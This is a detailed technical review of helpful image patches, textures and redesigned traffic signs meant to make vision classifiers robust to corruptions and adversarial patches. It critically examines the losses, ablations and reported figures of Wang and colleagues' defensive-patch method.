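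### Textures for three-dimensional objects

A flat patch is visible only from some directions, so Salman and colleagues also computed textures, which cover the whole surface of an object such as a toy plane. The designer needs a set of background pictures and a mesh, which is a digital model of the object's shape. The texture is a flat image, 200 by 200 pixels in their experiments, that software wraps around the mesh.

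Each round begins with a random background and a random position and orientation for the object. A program called a renderer then draws the textured object in front of the background, and the classifier labels the picture. As with patches, the aim is to lower the loss for the correct class, here by changing the texture's colours.

An ordinary renderer produces a picture but doesn't provide gradients, which would show how the picture would change if, for example, one point of the texture became redder. The researchers work around this by rendering the object a second time in the same position, with a texture whose colour at row $i$ and column $j$ is the pair of numbers $(i, j)$. Every pixel in the second picture therefore shows which point of the texture is visible there.

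With this map, the software can build a rough copy of the picture. It looks up the texture colour for each pixel on the object and uses the background for all other pixels. The rough copy, $x_{drend}$, has a simple gradient, while the real rendering, $x_{rend}$, has the right appearance. The algorithm combines them:

$$x_{unadv} = x_{drend} - \operatorname{detach}(x_{drend}) + x_{rend}$$

"Detach" means that the software treats a quantity as a constant when it computes gradients. The first two terms cancel when the software computes the picture, so the classifier receives the realistic rendering, but only the first term contributes to the gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the same idea in their attack on JPEG compression.

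The approximation ignores warping and lighting, including shadows that darken part of the texture. Salman and colleagues still used it to make textures that helped a model recognise vehicles in a simulator. They also made a texture for a simulated landing pad. The model there estimates a position instead of choosing a class, so they replaced cross-entropy with the squared error of the estimate and left the method otherwise unchanged.

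Progress in computing textures can also help attackers, because an attack differs only in the direction of the optimisation. *Tex3D* (2026) optimises textures to make robot-control models fail, averaging over random transformations as the patch algorithm does. On one set of tasks, its textures raised a model's failure rate from 11.8% to 81.1%, while random noise raised it only to 18.8%.

### What the method requires

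The main limitation Salman and colleagues acknowledge is that the method needs gradients. The designer must be able to compute how the loss changes with the object's properties, or have a close substitute, such as a simulator that provides gradients. The pasting formula is enough for a flat patch, but a good substitute may be hard to build for an object whose appearance depends on reflections or moving parts.

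Computing the gradient also requires the model's weights, so a designer without them, such as a road authority, has to compute the patch on another model and rely on it transferring to the target model.

Salman and colleagues tested only classification and position estimation, not object detection. They also kept the model fixed throughout, although a company that controls both the model and the objects might gain more accuracy by designing them together. They left both extensions to later researchers.

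### Later changes to the method

Some later work makes the simulation more realistic. *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers* (2021) reports that patches optimised on three-dimensional objects under simulated lighting and cameras raised the score of the correct class more than patches optimised on flat images. Ran, Yuan and Zheng (2025), in *You Always Recognize Me (YARM)*, used radiance fields, learned three-dimensional models of a scene that software can render from any angle. They found that some features of a helpful appearance work on differently shaped objects of the same class, so a designer may not need to start again for every model of car. In their experiments, changing the object's appearance worked better than restoring the damaged images or fine-tuning the model.

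Unadversarial patches also have splashes of bright colour that few people would want on their belongings. *NSA* (2023), short for "naturalistic support artifact", replaces them with objects that look natural in the scene. A trained generator produces these objects, and the designer places them near the thing to be recognised. This limits the patterns to natural-looking ones, whereas the original algorithm can use any colours that lower the loss.

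The largest change came in 2024, when two groups redesigned traffic signs and trained the model at the same time. Both groups aimed to defend against deliberate attacks, which Salman and colleagues had not tested.

Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, start from the fact that official standards determine what a traffic sign looks like. Instead of adding a patch to one object, they change the standard $S$ for all classes, together with the model $F$:

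$$\min_{S,\,F}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} L(F(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a picture of a sign made according to $S$. The attacker tries to maximise the loss, and the designer tries to minimise that maximum. The result should therefore be a set of signs that a model can recognise even under the worst permitted attack, whereas an unadversarial patch only lowers the average loss when there is no attacker.

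The method of Shua and colleagues changes the symbol and colour of each sign. Symbols come from a pool of alternatives, so the software can't use a gradient to choose them. It tries each alternative for one class, trains a model on the resulting signs, and keeps the symbol that gives the best accuracy under attack. For colours, it follows the gradient of the loss on attacked images, one class at a time. Shua and colleagues found that they had to keep training the model while the colours changed, because a model already trained on the old colours is most robust on signs with those colours. An unadversarial patch works with a fixed model, probably because the patch has thousands of adjustable values, while a plain colour has only three.

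Combined with adversarial training, the new designs raised accuracy under attack by up to 25.18% over the best existing methods, and also raised accuracy on clean images. The researchers also tested the signs on people, who recognised those designed against one type of attack just as well as standard signs, and those designed against the other type slightly less well. The evaluation covered only seven symbols, on computer-generated pictures of signs.

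*RED* (Yang, 2024) changes the background of each sign to a grid of colours specific to its class. The classifier labels many views, each showing only a small part of the image, and the final answer is the label with the most votes. An adversarial patch can corrupt only the votes from views that contain it. This kind of voting existed before, but it reduces accuracy on ordinary signs because a small piece of a stop sign is often just red. Yang's software chooses the grid colours to minimise the loss over these partial views, so that almost any piece of the sign identifies its class.

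In tests on LISA, a set of US road signs, views showing 13% of the image were enough for 50% accuracy with ordinary signs and 96% with a grid of three by three colours. On GTSRB, a German set with 43 classes, the same grid raised accuracy only from 48% to 61%, but with views of 20% it raised it from 71% to 98%. Finer grids did not help further in the smallest views. Accuracy with the full system, including under adversarial patches that covered 10% or 30% of the image, was as follows:

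| Signs and defence | Clean | 10% patch | 30% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, no defence | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| LISA, voting only | 82% | 75% | 63% |
| LISA, voting and redesigned signs | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| GTSRB, no defence | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| GTSRB, voting only | 84% | 91% | 87% |
| GTSRB, voting and redesigned signs | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Yang also printed eight of the redesigned signs and photographed each about 50 times, in different places, weather and light. Accuracy under patch attacks stayed between 93% and 99%, even when the attacker used several small patches to reach more of the views.

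These results are better than those of most defences that clean the image, but they depend on changing the signs and the model together. A road authority could print either design on its own, but neither study gives much reason to expect the same protection unless carmakers also retrained their models on the new signs and, in Yang's case, added the voting.

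## Building a defensive patch from a class prior and several models

Wang and colleagues designed their defensive patch to help models that were not used to make it, such as those in cars that pass a road authority's signs, and to work against many kinds of common corruptions and attacks. Their method starts with a pattern that one network already recognises as the right class, adapts a copy of it to each of four other networks, and merges the four copies into one patch.

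The method draws heavily on an attack from the same research group. In *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) computed stickers that make shop software misidentify products. They too built a starting pattern and then refined it on a model. They took the starting texture from product pictures that the model often got wrong, because such pictures lie close to the boundary between classes, where a small change to the image is enough to alter the prediction. A defensive patch instead starts from a pattern that is as typical of its class as possible.

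### A frame around the object

The patch $\delta$ replaces part of the image $x$ according to the rule

$$x \oplus \delta = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot \delta$$

This is the formula for pasting unadversarial patches, but without the random rotation, resizing and shift. $M$ is again the mask, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Liu and colleagues used the same formula for their attack.

The mask is a square frame, like the border of a traffic sign, so that the object inside it stays visible to people and models. On a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels, a frame two pixels wide leaves an inner square of 28 by 28. The frame covers 1,024 − 784 = 240 pixels, or 23% of the image, and has 720 adjustable colour values. Wang and colleagues set the patch size to one fifth of the image. A two-pixel frame comes closest to that, since a one-pixel frame covers only 12%.

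They define success by comparing predictions. If $x'$ is a damaged version of $x$, the model $F$ should predict the same class for the damaged image with the patch as for the clean image without it:

$$F(x' \oplus \delta) = F(x)$$

The patch must also leave the prediction on the clean image unchanged. Read literally, this definition puts an undamaged patch on an already damaged image. Salman and colleagues instead pasted their patches before adding corruptions. The main text of the defensive-patch paper doesn't state which order its digital tests used.

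### The class prior

The first stage produces a class prior, a frame that a network assigns to the right class even when there is nothing inside it. The starting image is black with a white frame. Wang and colleagues feed this image to VGG-19, an ImageNet-era network that they call the pattern extraction model, and adjust the colours of the frame to minimise

$$L_p = -\log P_{\text{VGG-19}}(k \mid \delta_0^k)$$

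Here $\delta_0^k$ is the frame for class $k$, and $P$ is the probability that VGG-19 assigns to that class. This stage needs no photographs, and any network trained for the task could replace VGG-19.

The paper describes $L_p$ as an entropy-based loss that reduces the network's uncertainty. More exactly, it is the cross-entropy for a chosen class $k$. Reducing the entropy alone would make the network confident in some class, but not necessarily in $k$.

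Leaving out the photographs probably makes the frame stronger. Clean photographs that the model already recognises barely influence a patch's gradient, whereas an empty frame has to supply all the evidence for the class. That extra evidence could decide the prediction when snow hides most of the sign.

An empty frame that a network classifies as a stop sign could also be risky. Unadversarial patches did considerable harm when placed on the wrong object, and the main experiments on defensive patches include no test of this kind.

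### One intermediate patch for each model

The second stage uses clean photographs and four source models: VGG-16, ResNet-50, and two more compact networks, ShuffleNet-V2 and MobileNet-V3. Each model gets its own copy of the patch, called an intermediate patch. For model $F_i$, Wang and colleagues adjust the copy $\hat\delta^{k,i}$ to maximise

$$L_t = y^k \cdot \log P_{F_i}(x \oplus \hat\delta^{k,i})$$

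over the images $x$ of class $k$. The label $y^k$ simply picks out the probability of the correct class. $L_t$ is therefore cross-entropy without its minus sign, and maximising it is the same as minimising the loss of an unadversarial patch. The images contain no snow, blur or attacks, so any protection against these has to come from the larger margin that the patch gives to the correct class.

The published procedure optimises the patch with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value separately. It includes no random changes of position, angle or lighting. A frame needs random positions less than a sticker does, because its position relative to the object is fixed, but changes of angle and distance still matter.

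### What a Gram matrix measures

The four intermediate patches start out identical but diverge because each follows the gradient of a different network. Wang and colleagues compare the patches' Gram matrices to merge them.

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced the use of Gram matrices to describe textures. Each layer of an image network contains many feature detectors, which respond to such things as edges or patches of colour. Every detector produces one number for each position in the image. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of detector $i$ at position $k$, the Gram matrix is

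$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

Suppose a stripe detector responds with 2, 0 and 1 at three positions, and a red detector responds with 1, 0 and 3 at the same positions. The entry that combines them is 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×3 = 5. The stripe detector combined with itself gives 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, and the red detector with itself gives 1 + 0 + 9 = 10. The whole matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ 5 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

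If the red areas move and the red detector now responds with 0, 3 and 1, its own entry is still 10, but the combined entry drops from 5 to 1. The combined entry therefore measures how much stripes and redness occur in the same places. It doesn't record where those places are, because shuffling the three positions in the same way for both detectors leaves the matrix unchanged.

To copy a texture, Gatys and colleagues start with random noise and adjust its pixels until its Gram matrices match those of the original. The result has the same kind of surface but a different layout. The matrices also contain a lot of information about which objects are in a picture. A simple classifier that used only the Gram matrix of a late layer included the right ImageNet class among its five best guesses 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network.

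### Merging the patches

Wang and colleagues adjust the shared patch $\delta^k$ to minimise

$$L_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| G(x\oplus\delta^k) - G(x\oplus\hat\delta^{k,i}) \right\|_2^2$$

where $N$ is the number of source models, here four. The loss is low when the image with the shared patch has a Gram matrix close to those of the images with the intermediate patches.

The paper explains that Gram matrices represent correlations between features, but its formula uses no features. It defines the matrix as

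$$G_{p,q}(I) = \sum_c I_{pc}\, I_{qc}$$

where $I_{pc}$ is the value of colour channel $c$ at position $p$ in the image. Each entry compares the colours of two pixels. A pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), and an orange one, (1, 0.5, 0), give an entry of 1, while a red pixel and a blue one, (0, 0, 1), give 0. For a CIFAR-10 image, this matrix has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, one for each position, and it keeps the layout that the usual Gram matrix discards.

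A grey image of only two pixels is enough to work out what minimising this version of $L_c$ does. Let one pixel belong to the photograph and have brightness 1, and let the other belong to the frame and have brightness $v$. The matrix is then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & v \\ v & v^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose two source models produce intermediate patches with $v = 0.2$ and $v = 0.8$. The two entries equal to $v$ fit best at a merged brightness of 0.5, the plain average, while the entry $v^2$ fits best at 0.58. The total loss is lowest at 0.53.

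In a full CIFAR-10 image with a two-pixel frame, about 87% of the entries that can differ pair a frame pixel with a pixel of the photograph. For these entries, the best merged colour is again the plain average, so minimising $L_c$ as printed should give roughly the average of the four intermediate patches. Averaging could still be useful, because it keeps colours that all four patches share and weakens those that appear in only one. But this version of $L_c$ doesn't include a network, so it can't measure how models process an image.

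Other research suggests that this difference matters. When Gatys and colleagues matched Gram matrices only in the lowest layer of a network, the one closest to the pixels, the textures looked much like noise. The method failed completely on a network with random weights, so the useful information comes from what the network has learned. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) compared Gram matrices from 12 networks with the 47 categories, such as "striped" and "bumpy", that people had assigned to 5,640 pictures of textures. Deeper layers generally matched the human categories better, but even the best layer provided only about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits of information needed to identify the category.

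Wang and colleagues may not have used the formula as printed. Liu and colleagues computed their Gram matrices from network features, as is usual, and one result in the 2022 paper is hard to explain if the matrices were computed from pixels. With a single source model, the pixel version of $L_c$ reaches zero only when the shared patch exactly copies the intermediate patch, at least for an ordinary colour photograph. Merging should then add nothing, yet Wang and colleagues report that $L_c$ improved accuracy on other models in almost every single-source comparison. Either their code computes something else, or the gain comes from another part of the procedure, such as stopping before the copy is exact. Anyone reproducing the patches should check which matrix the released code uses.

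### The full procedure

The version of the paper submitted for review sets out the whole algorithm. Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. For each class, start with a white frame on a black image and lower $L_p$ for a set number of steps. The result is the class prior.
2. Use each prior as the first version of the shared patch for its class.
3. Take one class and give each of the four classifiers a copy of its shared patch. Go through the clean images of the class and adjust each copy to raise $L_t$ on its own classifier.
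4. Go through the same images again and adjust the shared patch to lower $L_c$, which brings it closer to the four copies.
5. Do steps 3 and 4 for every other class.
6. Repeat from step 3 for up to 20 rounds, starting each round with the latest shared patches.

$L_p$ appears only in step 1, so the class prior is a starting point that later rounds can change. It can still affect the final patch, because gradient methods often reach different solutions from different starting points.

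The procedure requires the weights of all four classifiers and of VGG-19, but not those of the model that will classify the patched images. Even a patch that the paper describes as made on a single model uses a second network, VGG-19, for its prior. This gives it a small advantage in comparisons with unadversarial patches made on one model.

### Local patterns and global correlations

Wang and colleagues explain the design with two ideas about recognition. The first is that models rely heavily on local patterns, so a patch full of patterns typical of its class should help against many kinds of damage. The second is that different models respond to similar relations across the whole image, so a patch that captures these relations should transfer from one model to another. In their account, $L_p$ supplies the local patterns and $L_c$ the global relations.

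The earlier research they cite supports these ideas only indirectly. For local patterns, they cite work on recognising emotions, eyes and human behaviour. For shared global perception, they cite a psychological study of how people perceive faces and shapes, a paper on whether neural networks fill in incomplete shapes, and an attack from their own group.

The formulas fit the first idea better than the second. $L_p$ puts evidence for the class into the frame, although it doesn't favour small, local patterns over one large pattern that runs all the way round. $L_c$ as printed compares the colours of distant pixels, which is literally global but unrelated to what makes a model recognise a class. Only the four versions of $L_t$ involve the four classifiers. If the patches transfer better than others, the simplest explanation is that each one has to work reasonably well for several networks at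 once.

### How much each loss contributes

An ablation is an experiment that removes parts of a method to see how much each one matters. Wang and colleagues made patches with four source models on CIFAR-10 and tested them under common corruptions and two attacks. One attack adds a beam of light to the scene, and the other adds an adversarial patch. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Patch | Corruptions | Light attack | Patch attack |
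|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.51 | 85.65 | 53.51 |
| $L_t$ only | 61.73 | 88.90 | 46.45 |
| $L_t$ and $L_p$ | 71.21 | 94.35 | 59.02 |
| $L_t$, $L_p$ and $L_c$ | 76.04 | 96.04 | 68.81 |

The ablation doesn't specify which model was tested, but the full method's scores under corruptions and light match those of ResNet-50 in the main results. The row without a patch also comes from the main results. Under patch attacks, the main results give 70.81% and the ablation gives 68.81%, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

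Under corruptions, the full method removes about half of the model's errors. The class prior contributes 9.5 percentage points and the merging step 4.8. The patch made with $L_t$ alone scores almost the same as an unadversarial patch made on the same four models, which reached 62.55%, as expected, since both minimise the same loss.

Under patch attacks, the frame made with $L_t$ alone is 7 points worse than no frame. Adding the prior gains 12.6 points, which more than makes up for the loss. A patch can evidently help against snow and noise while making the model easier to attack, so a designer can't infer one kind of protection from the other.

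These results support the claim that the prior helps against varied damage, but they don't show why. Using the prior adds a network, extra optimisation and a different starting point all at once. Optimising for longer with $L_t$ alone, or making the prior with one of the four source models, would help separate these effects. The paper also gives a single accuracy for each setting, with no measure of how much it would vary if the researchers remade the patches.

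### Frames of other shapes

Some objects don't have room for a square frame, so Wang and colleagues tried circular, triangular and trapezoidal masks with roughly equal numbers of pixels. They tested the patches on clean, corrupted and attacked images and concluded that the shape had very little effect.

The main text gives results for VGG-16 on clean images. Accuracy was 92.67% without a patch, 99.78% with the circle, 98.87% with the triangle and 99.93% with the trapezoid. All three shapes clearly help, but scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences between them to appear. Even so, the triangle left about 16 times as many errors as the trapezoid, roughly 113 against 7 for every 10,000 images.

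This result is encouraging for a road authority because traffic signs come in several shapes. The only change needed is a new mask, and the optimisation then finds colours for the area the mask allows.

### Attention maps

Wang and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find out how the patches change a model's predictions. Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the image areas that contributed most to a prediction. It takes the feature maps from a late layer of the network, weights each by how strongly the class's score depends on it, and adds them up. The heat maps were concentrated in small areas without the patch and spread over more of the image with it. The researchers conclude that the model was using more global features, and that this is why the patches improve robustness and transfer.

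The maps are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the researchers selected only damaged images that the model got wrong without the patch and right with it. A heat map will usually change when the prediction changes, whatever the cause. A comparison with unadversarial patches would also have been useful, since any helpful patch might produce the same spread.

The shape of the patch could also explain this result. A frame runs along all four sides of the object, so a model that responds strongly to the frame will have a heat map that reaches all four sides, even if the model uses less of the object than before. Comparing the amount of heat on the frame with the amount inside it could help distinguish the two explanations.

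### Distance to the decision boundary

In a second analysis, Wang and colleagues measured how hard it is to change the prediction of a ResNet-50 model. They took 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each of the ten classes, and pushed each image towards other classes one small optimisation step at a time, both with and without the patches. They counted the steps until the prediction changed, which happens when the image crosses a decision boundary. This boundary separates the images that a model assigns to one class from those it assigns to another.

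The patched images generally needed more steps. For one class the researchers examined in detail, the distances to the other nine classes were all larger with the patch. This is better evidence than the heat maps because it covers a random sample of images instead of selected successes. It fits the simple explanation that a helpful patch widens the margin for error.

However, the number of steps measures distance only indirectly, because it also depends on the size of each step and how directly the optimisation moves towards the boundary. The size of the colour change would be easier to compare with the attack budgets in other research. ResNet-50 was also one of the four source models, so the margin could be much smaller on a model that the patch was not made for. Finally, the procedure continues until the prediction changes, so it measures only how much effort an attack takes, and a patient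 attacker may be willing to make that effort.

### Combining patches with adversarial training

A company can also combine a patch with a model-end defence. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained all four networks on attacks made with projected gradient descent, then tested them with and without defensive patches. The patches raised accuracy by an average of 29.32 percentage points under corruptions and 23.03 points under attack.

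These gains are about as large as the average gains the paper reports for ordinary networks, 31.10 and 20.18 points. Adversarial training therefore seems to leave most of the errors that the patches correct. One reason may be that it trains a model to handle faint noise spread over the whole image, while the tests used common corruptions, beams of light and visible adversarial patches.

The paper doesn't specify which models the researchers used to make the patches, and the usefulness of the result depends on this. If they made new patches on the adversarially trained networks, the experiment shows that a company with full access to a robust model can improve it further. If they reused the patches from the ordinary networks, the result would be more valuable to a road authority, because it would mean the same patches keep working after a carmaker retrains its model.

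## Results under corruptions and attacks not used in making the patch

Wang and colleagues made their patches from clean photographs, with no snow, blur or attacks, so their tests on CIFAR-10 measure whether a patch helps against damage not used to make it. The patches raised accuracy a great deal, but it is harder to tell how much of this gain would carry over to a real sign, because the paper leaves out some details of the tests and every patched picture carried a patch that matched the correct answer.

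### How the tests worked

The researchers tested VGG-16, ResNet-50, ShuffleNet-V2 and MobileNet-V3 on pictures damaged by 16 common corruptions, including fog, rain and Gaussian noise, following the methods of Hendrycks and Dietterich. They applied each corruption at five intensities, making 80 versions of each picture. They also used the light attack and the patch attack from the ablation.

The experiments compared defensive patches with unadversarial patches and with random resizing and padding. Both kinds of patch were made on all four models and tested on the same four, so only the corruptions and attacks were new. Patches do much worse on models that weren't used to make them, so these results don't predict how well the patches would work on other models.

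Averaged over the four models, accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Defence | Clean | Corruptions | Light attack | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 52.0 | 82.3 | 41.0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 91.0 | 50.7 | 76.6 | 49.7 |
| Unadversarial patch | 84.8 | 55.9 | 76.5 | 32.5 |
| Defensive patch | 99.2 | 84.4 | 97.0 | 61.0 |

Defensive patches did best in every column. They removed about two thirds of the errors under corruptions, five sixths under the light attack and one third under the patch attack. The light attack was fairly mild, since the models still labelled 82.3% of the pictures correctly without any defence.

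The weakest result was for VGG-16 under the patch attack, where the defensive patch raised accuracy from 19.99% to 40.83%. This gain of 21 percentage points was similar to the gains on the other three models, which ranged from 17 to 24, so VGG-16's low final accuracy reflects its low starting point. Under corruptions, VGG-16 had the highest accuracy of the four models, 91.02%, which suggests that a model's accuracy under corruptions does not reliably predict its accuracy under attack.

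On all four models, random resizing raised accuracy under the patch attack and lowered it under the light attack. It made almost no difference under corruptions, which is roughly what one would expect, because resizing moves a corruption such as snow along with the object.

The main results average each model's accuracy over all 80 combinations of corruption type and intensity. An average of 84.4% could mean similar accuracy in all of them, or nearly perfect accuracy in light fog and much lower accuracy in heavy noise. Wang and colleagues suggest using the patches on traffic signs in cities where it often snows, but a road authority there would need the results for snow, preferably at each intensity.

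### What the headline figures compare

Wang and colleagues summarise their results as an average improvement of 31.10 percentage points under corruptions and 20.18 under attack. Both numbers are average leads over the two rival defences, not gains from adding a patch to an undefended picture.

Under corruptions, defensive patches were 28.48 points ahead of unadversarial patches and 33.72 points ahead of random resizing. The average of the two leads is 31.10. Under attack there are four leads to average:

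| Lead of the defensive patch over | Light attack | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unadversarial patch | 20.51 | 28.50 |
| Random resizing and padding | 20.39 | 11.34 |

The defensive patch's leads over its two rivals under attack average 20.18 points. Compared with no defence, the patch gained 32.4 points under corruptions, 14.7 under the light attack and 20.0 under the patch attack, so its average gain under attack was 17.4. The published figure is higher mainly because it compares the patch with the rivals, and both of them made the models worse under the light attack.

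This also affects the comparison with adversarially trained networks, on which defensive patches gained 29.32 points under corruptions and 23.03 under attack. If those gains are relative to the same networks without patches, the comparable gains for ordinary networks are 32.4 and 17.4. In that case, the patches helped the adversarially trained networks slightly less against corruptions and somewhat more against attacks.

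Wang and colleagues also write that their patches beat the rivals on MobileNet-V3 by "up to" 44.11 and 22.88 points, but both figures match averages over corruptions and the two attacks. The largest single lead on that model was 50.99 points, over unadversarial patches under corruptions.

The results without a patch probably also contain a mistake. The table for patches made on four models gives ShuffleNet-V2 an accuracy of 93.65% on clean pictures and 52.04% under corruptions, and MobileNet-V3 92.33% and 49.71%. The table for patches made on one model gives each of these models the other's numbers. The two tables have the same results for both attacks, so someone probably swapped the two models in part of one table. The four-model averages are the same either way, but the gain under corruptions on each of these two models is uncertain by 2.3 points.

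### The comparison with unadversarial patches

The lead over unadversarial patches depends heavily on how many models each patch has to serve. Wang and colleagues also made separate patches for each model. The next table compares the average accuracy of these patches on their own models with that of the patches shared by all four:

| Patch | Corruptions, one model | Corruptions, four models | Patch attack, one model | Patch attack, four models |
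|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadversarial | 88.0 | 55.9 | 72.2 | 32.5 |
| Defensive | 94.0 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 61.0 |

With a separate patch for each model, the defensive patch leads the unadversarial method by 6.0 points under corruptions and 15.4 under the patch attack. With one patch shared by four models, it leads by 28.5 points in both tests. Most of the lead under corruptions therefore comes from the unadversarial method's poor results with a shared patch.

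The shared unadversarial patches surprisingly lowered MobileNet-V3's accuracy on clean photographs from about 93% to 73.14%, even though the method lowers the loss on such photographs and MobileNet-V3 was one of the source models. The shared defensive patches reached at least 98.82% on every model, so patterns that suit all four models do exist.

Wang and colleagues blame the averaging of the four models, which they think ignores features the models share. Unsuitable settings, such as too few optimisation steps, could also be responsible. Salman and colleagues made each of their patches on a single model, so there is no original result to check this against.

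The patch's position is a less likely explanation, because in the ablation, a frame made with only the unadversarial loss did no better under corruptions than the shared unadversarial patch.

A company that runs only one model has little reason to use a patch shared across models. If it made the patch on its own model alone, it could expect about 10 points more accuracy under corruptions and 27 points more under the patch attack. A shared patch is meant for objects that several different models will need to recognise.

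### Whether the snow also covers the patch

Salman and colleagues pasted their patches before applying the corruptions, as a realistic test requires, but the formal definition of a defensive patch has the opposite order. If $c$ is a corruption, the two procedures produce

$$c(x\oplus\delta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad c(x)\oplus\delta = (1-M)\odot c(x) + M\odot\delta$$

In the second formula, the frame keeps its original colours however severe the corruption is, so nearly a quarter of each picture in the CIFAR-10 tests would be uncorrupted.

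Fog shows how much this could matter. A simple fog model mixes each brightness value $v$ with white, turning it into $(1-a)v + a$, where $a$ is the thickness of the fog. Suppose two neighbouring pixels of the frame have brightness 0.1 and 0.9, and $a$ is 0.7. If the fog covers the frame, the values become 0.73 and 0.97, and the contrast between them falls from 0.8 to 0.24. If the software pastes the frame on afterwards, the frame's contrast stays at 0.8 while the object's shrinks by 70%, which would make the frame by far the clearest thing in the picture.

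Blur could have an even bigger effect because the frame is thin. It averages each pixel with its neighbours, which mixes the frame's colours with one another and with the edge of the object, so a blur only a few pixels wide could destroy much of the pattern.

Neither the published paper nor the version submitted for review makes clear whether Wang and colleagues added the defensive patches before or after corrupting the pictures. Accuracy with the shared defensive patch fell from 99.2% on clean pictures to 84.4% under corruptions, but this doesn't show that the patch was corrupted, because damage to the object alone could have caused the drop. The order could be checked in their released code, as could whether it was the same for both kinds of patch. They tested unadversarial patches with the original researchers' code, and the original experiments applied the corruptions last. If the defensive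 patches were added after the corruptions, the comparison would be unfair.

Helpful patches don't depend entirely on this advantage. Salman and colleagues applied the corruptions last and still measured an average gain of 31.7 points on ImageNet. That result makes a large gain for defensive patches plausible, but it can't confirm the 32.4-point figure, which comes from different pictures, models and patches.

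The order matters under attack too. A real beam of light would fall on the frame as well as the object, and an attacker could put a sticker partly over the frame. If the software adds the frame last, it erases any part of the beam or sticker that overlaps the frame.

### Whether the attacks took the patch into account

An attacker designs a sticker to fool a model on a certain kind of picture, and adding a frame changes the pictures. The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers reused attacks computed on pictures without frames or computed them again with the frames in place.

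If the attacks were reused, the 61.0% accuracy under the patch attack applies only to an attacker who computed a sticker for the object without its frame and then used it on the framed one. An attacker who has seen the framed object could account for the frame when computing the sticker. This can make a large difference, as it did for random resizing and padding, an image-cleaning defence that gave no protection once the attack properly accounted for the resizing.

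Corruptions such as snow don't change in response to the patch, so the results under corruptions avoid the problem of attacks adapted to it. The main uncertainty for corruptions is whether the patch is added before or after the image is corrupted.

### Whether the patch simply tells the model the answer

Unlike cleaning software, a patch can add information about the object, because a person who knows the class chooses it. Let $Y$ be the true class, $X$ the picture and $\delta_Y$ the frame for that class. If all ten frames are different and the frame remains undamaged, then

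$$I(Y;\, X\oplus\delta_Y) = H(Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the total information needed to name the class. For ten equally common classes this is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, and a frame with 720 colour values has ample room for it. The equation holds even if $X$ is solid grey. In principle, a model could label every picture correctly by looking only at the frame.

Several facts suggest that the models in these tests did something like this. One is that the loss $L_p$ trains an empty frame to determine the model's answer by itself, much as the stickers of Brown and colleagues do, except that the frame is trained toward the correct class.

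The ablation also fits this explanation. Adding $L_p$, which makes a frame recognisable without an object, helped more than the merging step did under both corruptions and the patch attack.

The accuracy on clean pictures suggests even more strongly that the patch does more than help the model recognise objects despite damage. VGG-16 labelled 92.67% of clean pictures correctly without a patch and 99.98% with a patch made for it, which cut its errors from 733 to 2 in every 10,000 pictures. With the same patch, it labelled 98.16% of corrupted pictures correctly, a higher rate than on clean pictures without the patch. If the patch only offset the damage, one would expect accuracy on corrupted pictures to stay below 92.67%.

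This also conflicts with the paper's definition, which requires a patch to leave the model's predictions on clean pictures unchanged. The increase from 92.67% to 99.98% means that the patch changed at least 7.3% of those predictions, though for the better.

Needing to know the correct class in advance is not a drawback for some uses. A road authority, for example, knows which sign it is putting up and wants cars to recognise it. But this knowledge changes what the experiments measure. Random resizing gets no information about the correct class, so its 50.7% accuracy under corruptions is not comparable with the 84.4% of a method that is given the class. Unadversarial patches are the fairer comparison because their makers also know the class.

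Wang and colleagues propose software that would automatically add the patch to each picture before the model sees it. In its simplest form, this would not work, because the software would have to recognise the object to choose the right patch. VGG-16 without a patch recognises only 54.67% of corrupted pictures, so if the software relied on its guesses, nearly half of the patches would support a wrong answer. Anti-adversaries have the same weakness.

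### Evidence that the object still matters

Wang and colleagues believe their patches help a model make better use of the whole picture, including the object. But their heat maps and measurements of the distance to the decision boundary could look much the same if the model were responding mainly to the frame.

The wrong-class test by Salman and colleagues is better evidence, because the model followed the object about twice as often as the patch.

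However, a patch that works as a label could also produce this result. Suppose that the object and the frame each add to the score of a class. A clear picture of a deer might give "deer" a score of 6 and "frog" a score of 1. A frog frame that adds 4 to "frog" would raise it only to 5, so the model would still classify the picture as a deer. In thick fog, the deer might give "deer" a score of only 2. If enough of the frame remained visible, "frog" would then score higher, by 5 to 2, and the model would classify the picture as a frog.

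With the correct frame, the model would answer "deer" whether the picture was clear or foggy. But in fog the frame would determine the answer, even though the wrong-class test on a clear picture would suggest that the object mattered more. The published test used pictures without added corruptions, so it can't rule this out. It also used unadversarial patches, and defensive patches might override the object more often because their makers first train them to work without an object.

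The explanation that Wang and colleagues prefer holds only if the frame changes how strongly the model responds to the deer itself, rather than just adding to a score. None of their experiments separates these two effects.

### Codes, photographs and noise as patches

If a patch works by indicating the class to the model, simpler class markers might work just as well. Salman and colleagues tested some of these on ImageNet, including QR codes. They tested the same markers on CIFAR-10, except for QR codes, because CIFAR-10 images are too small to hold a readable one.

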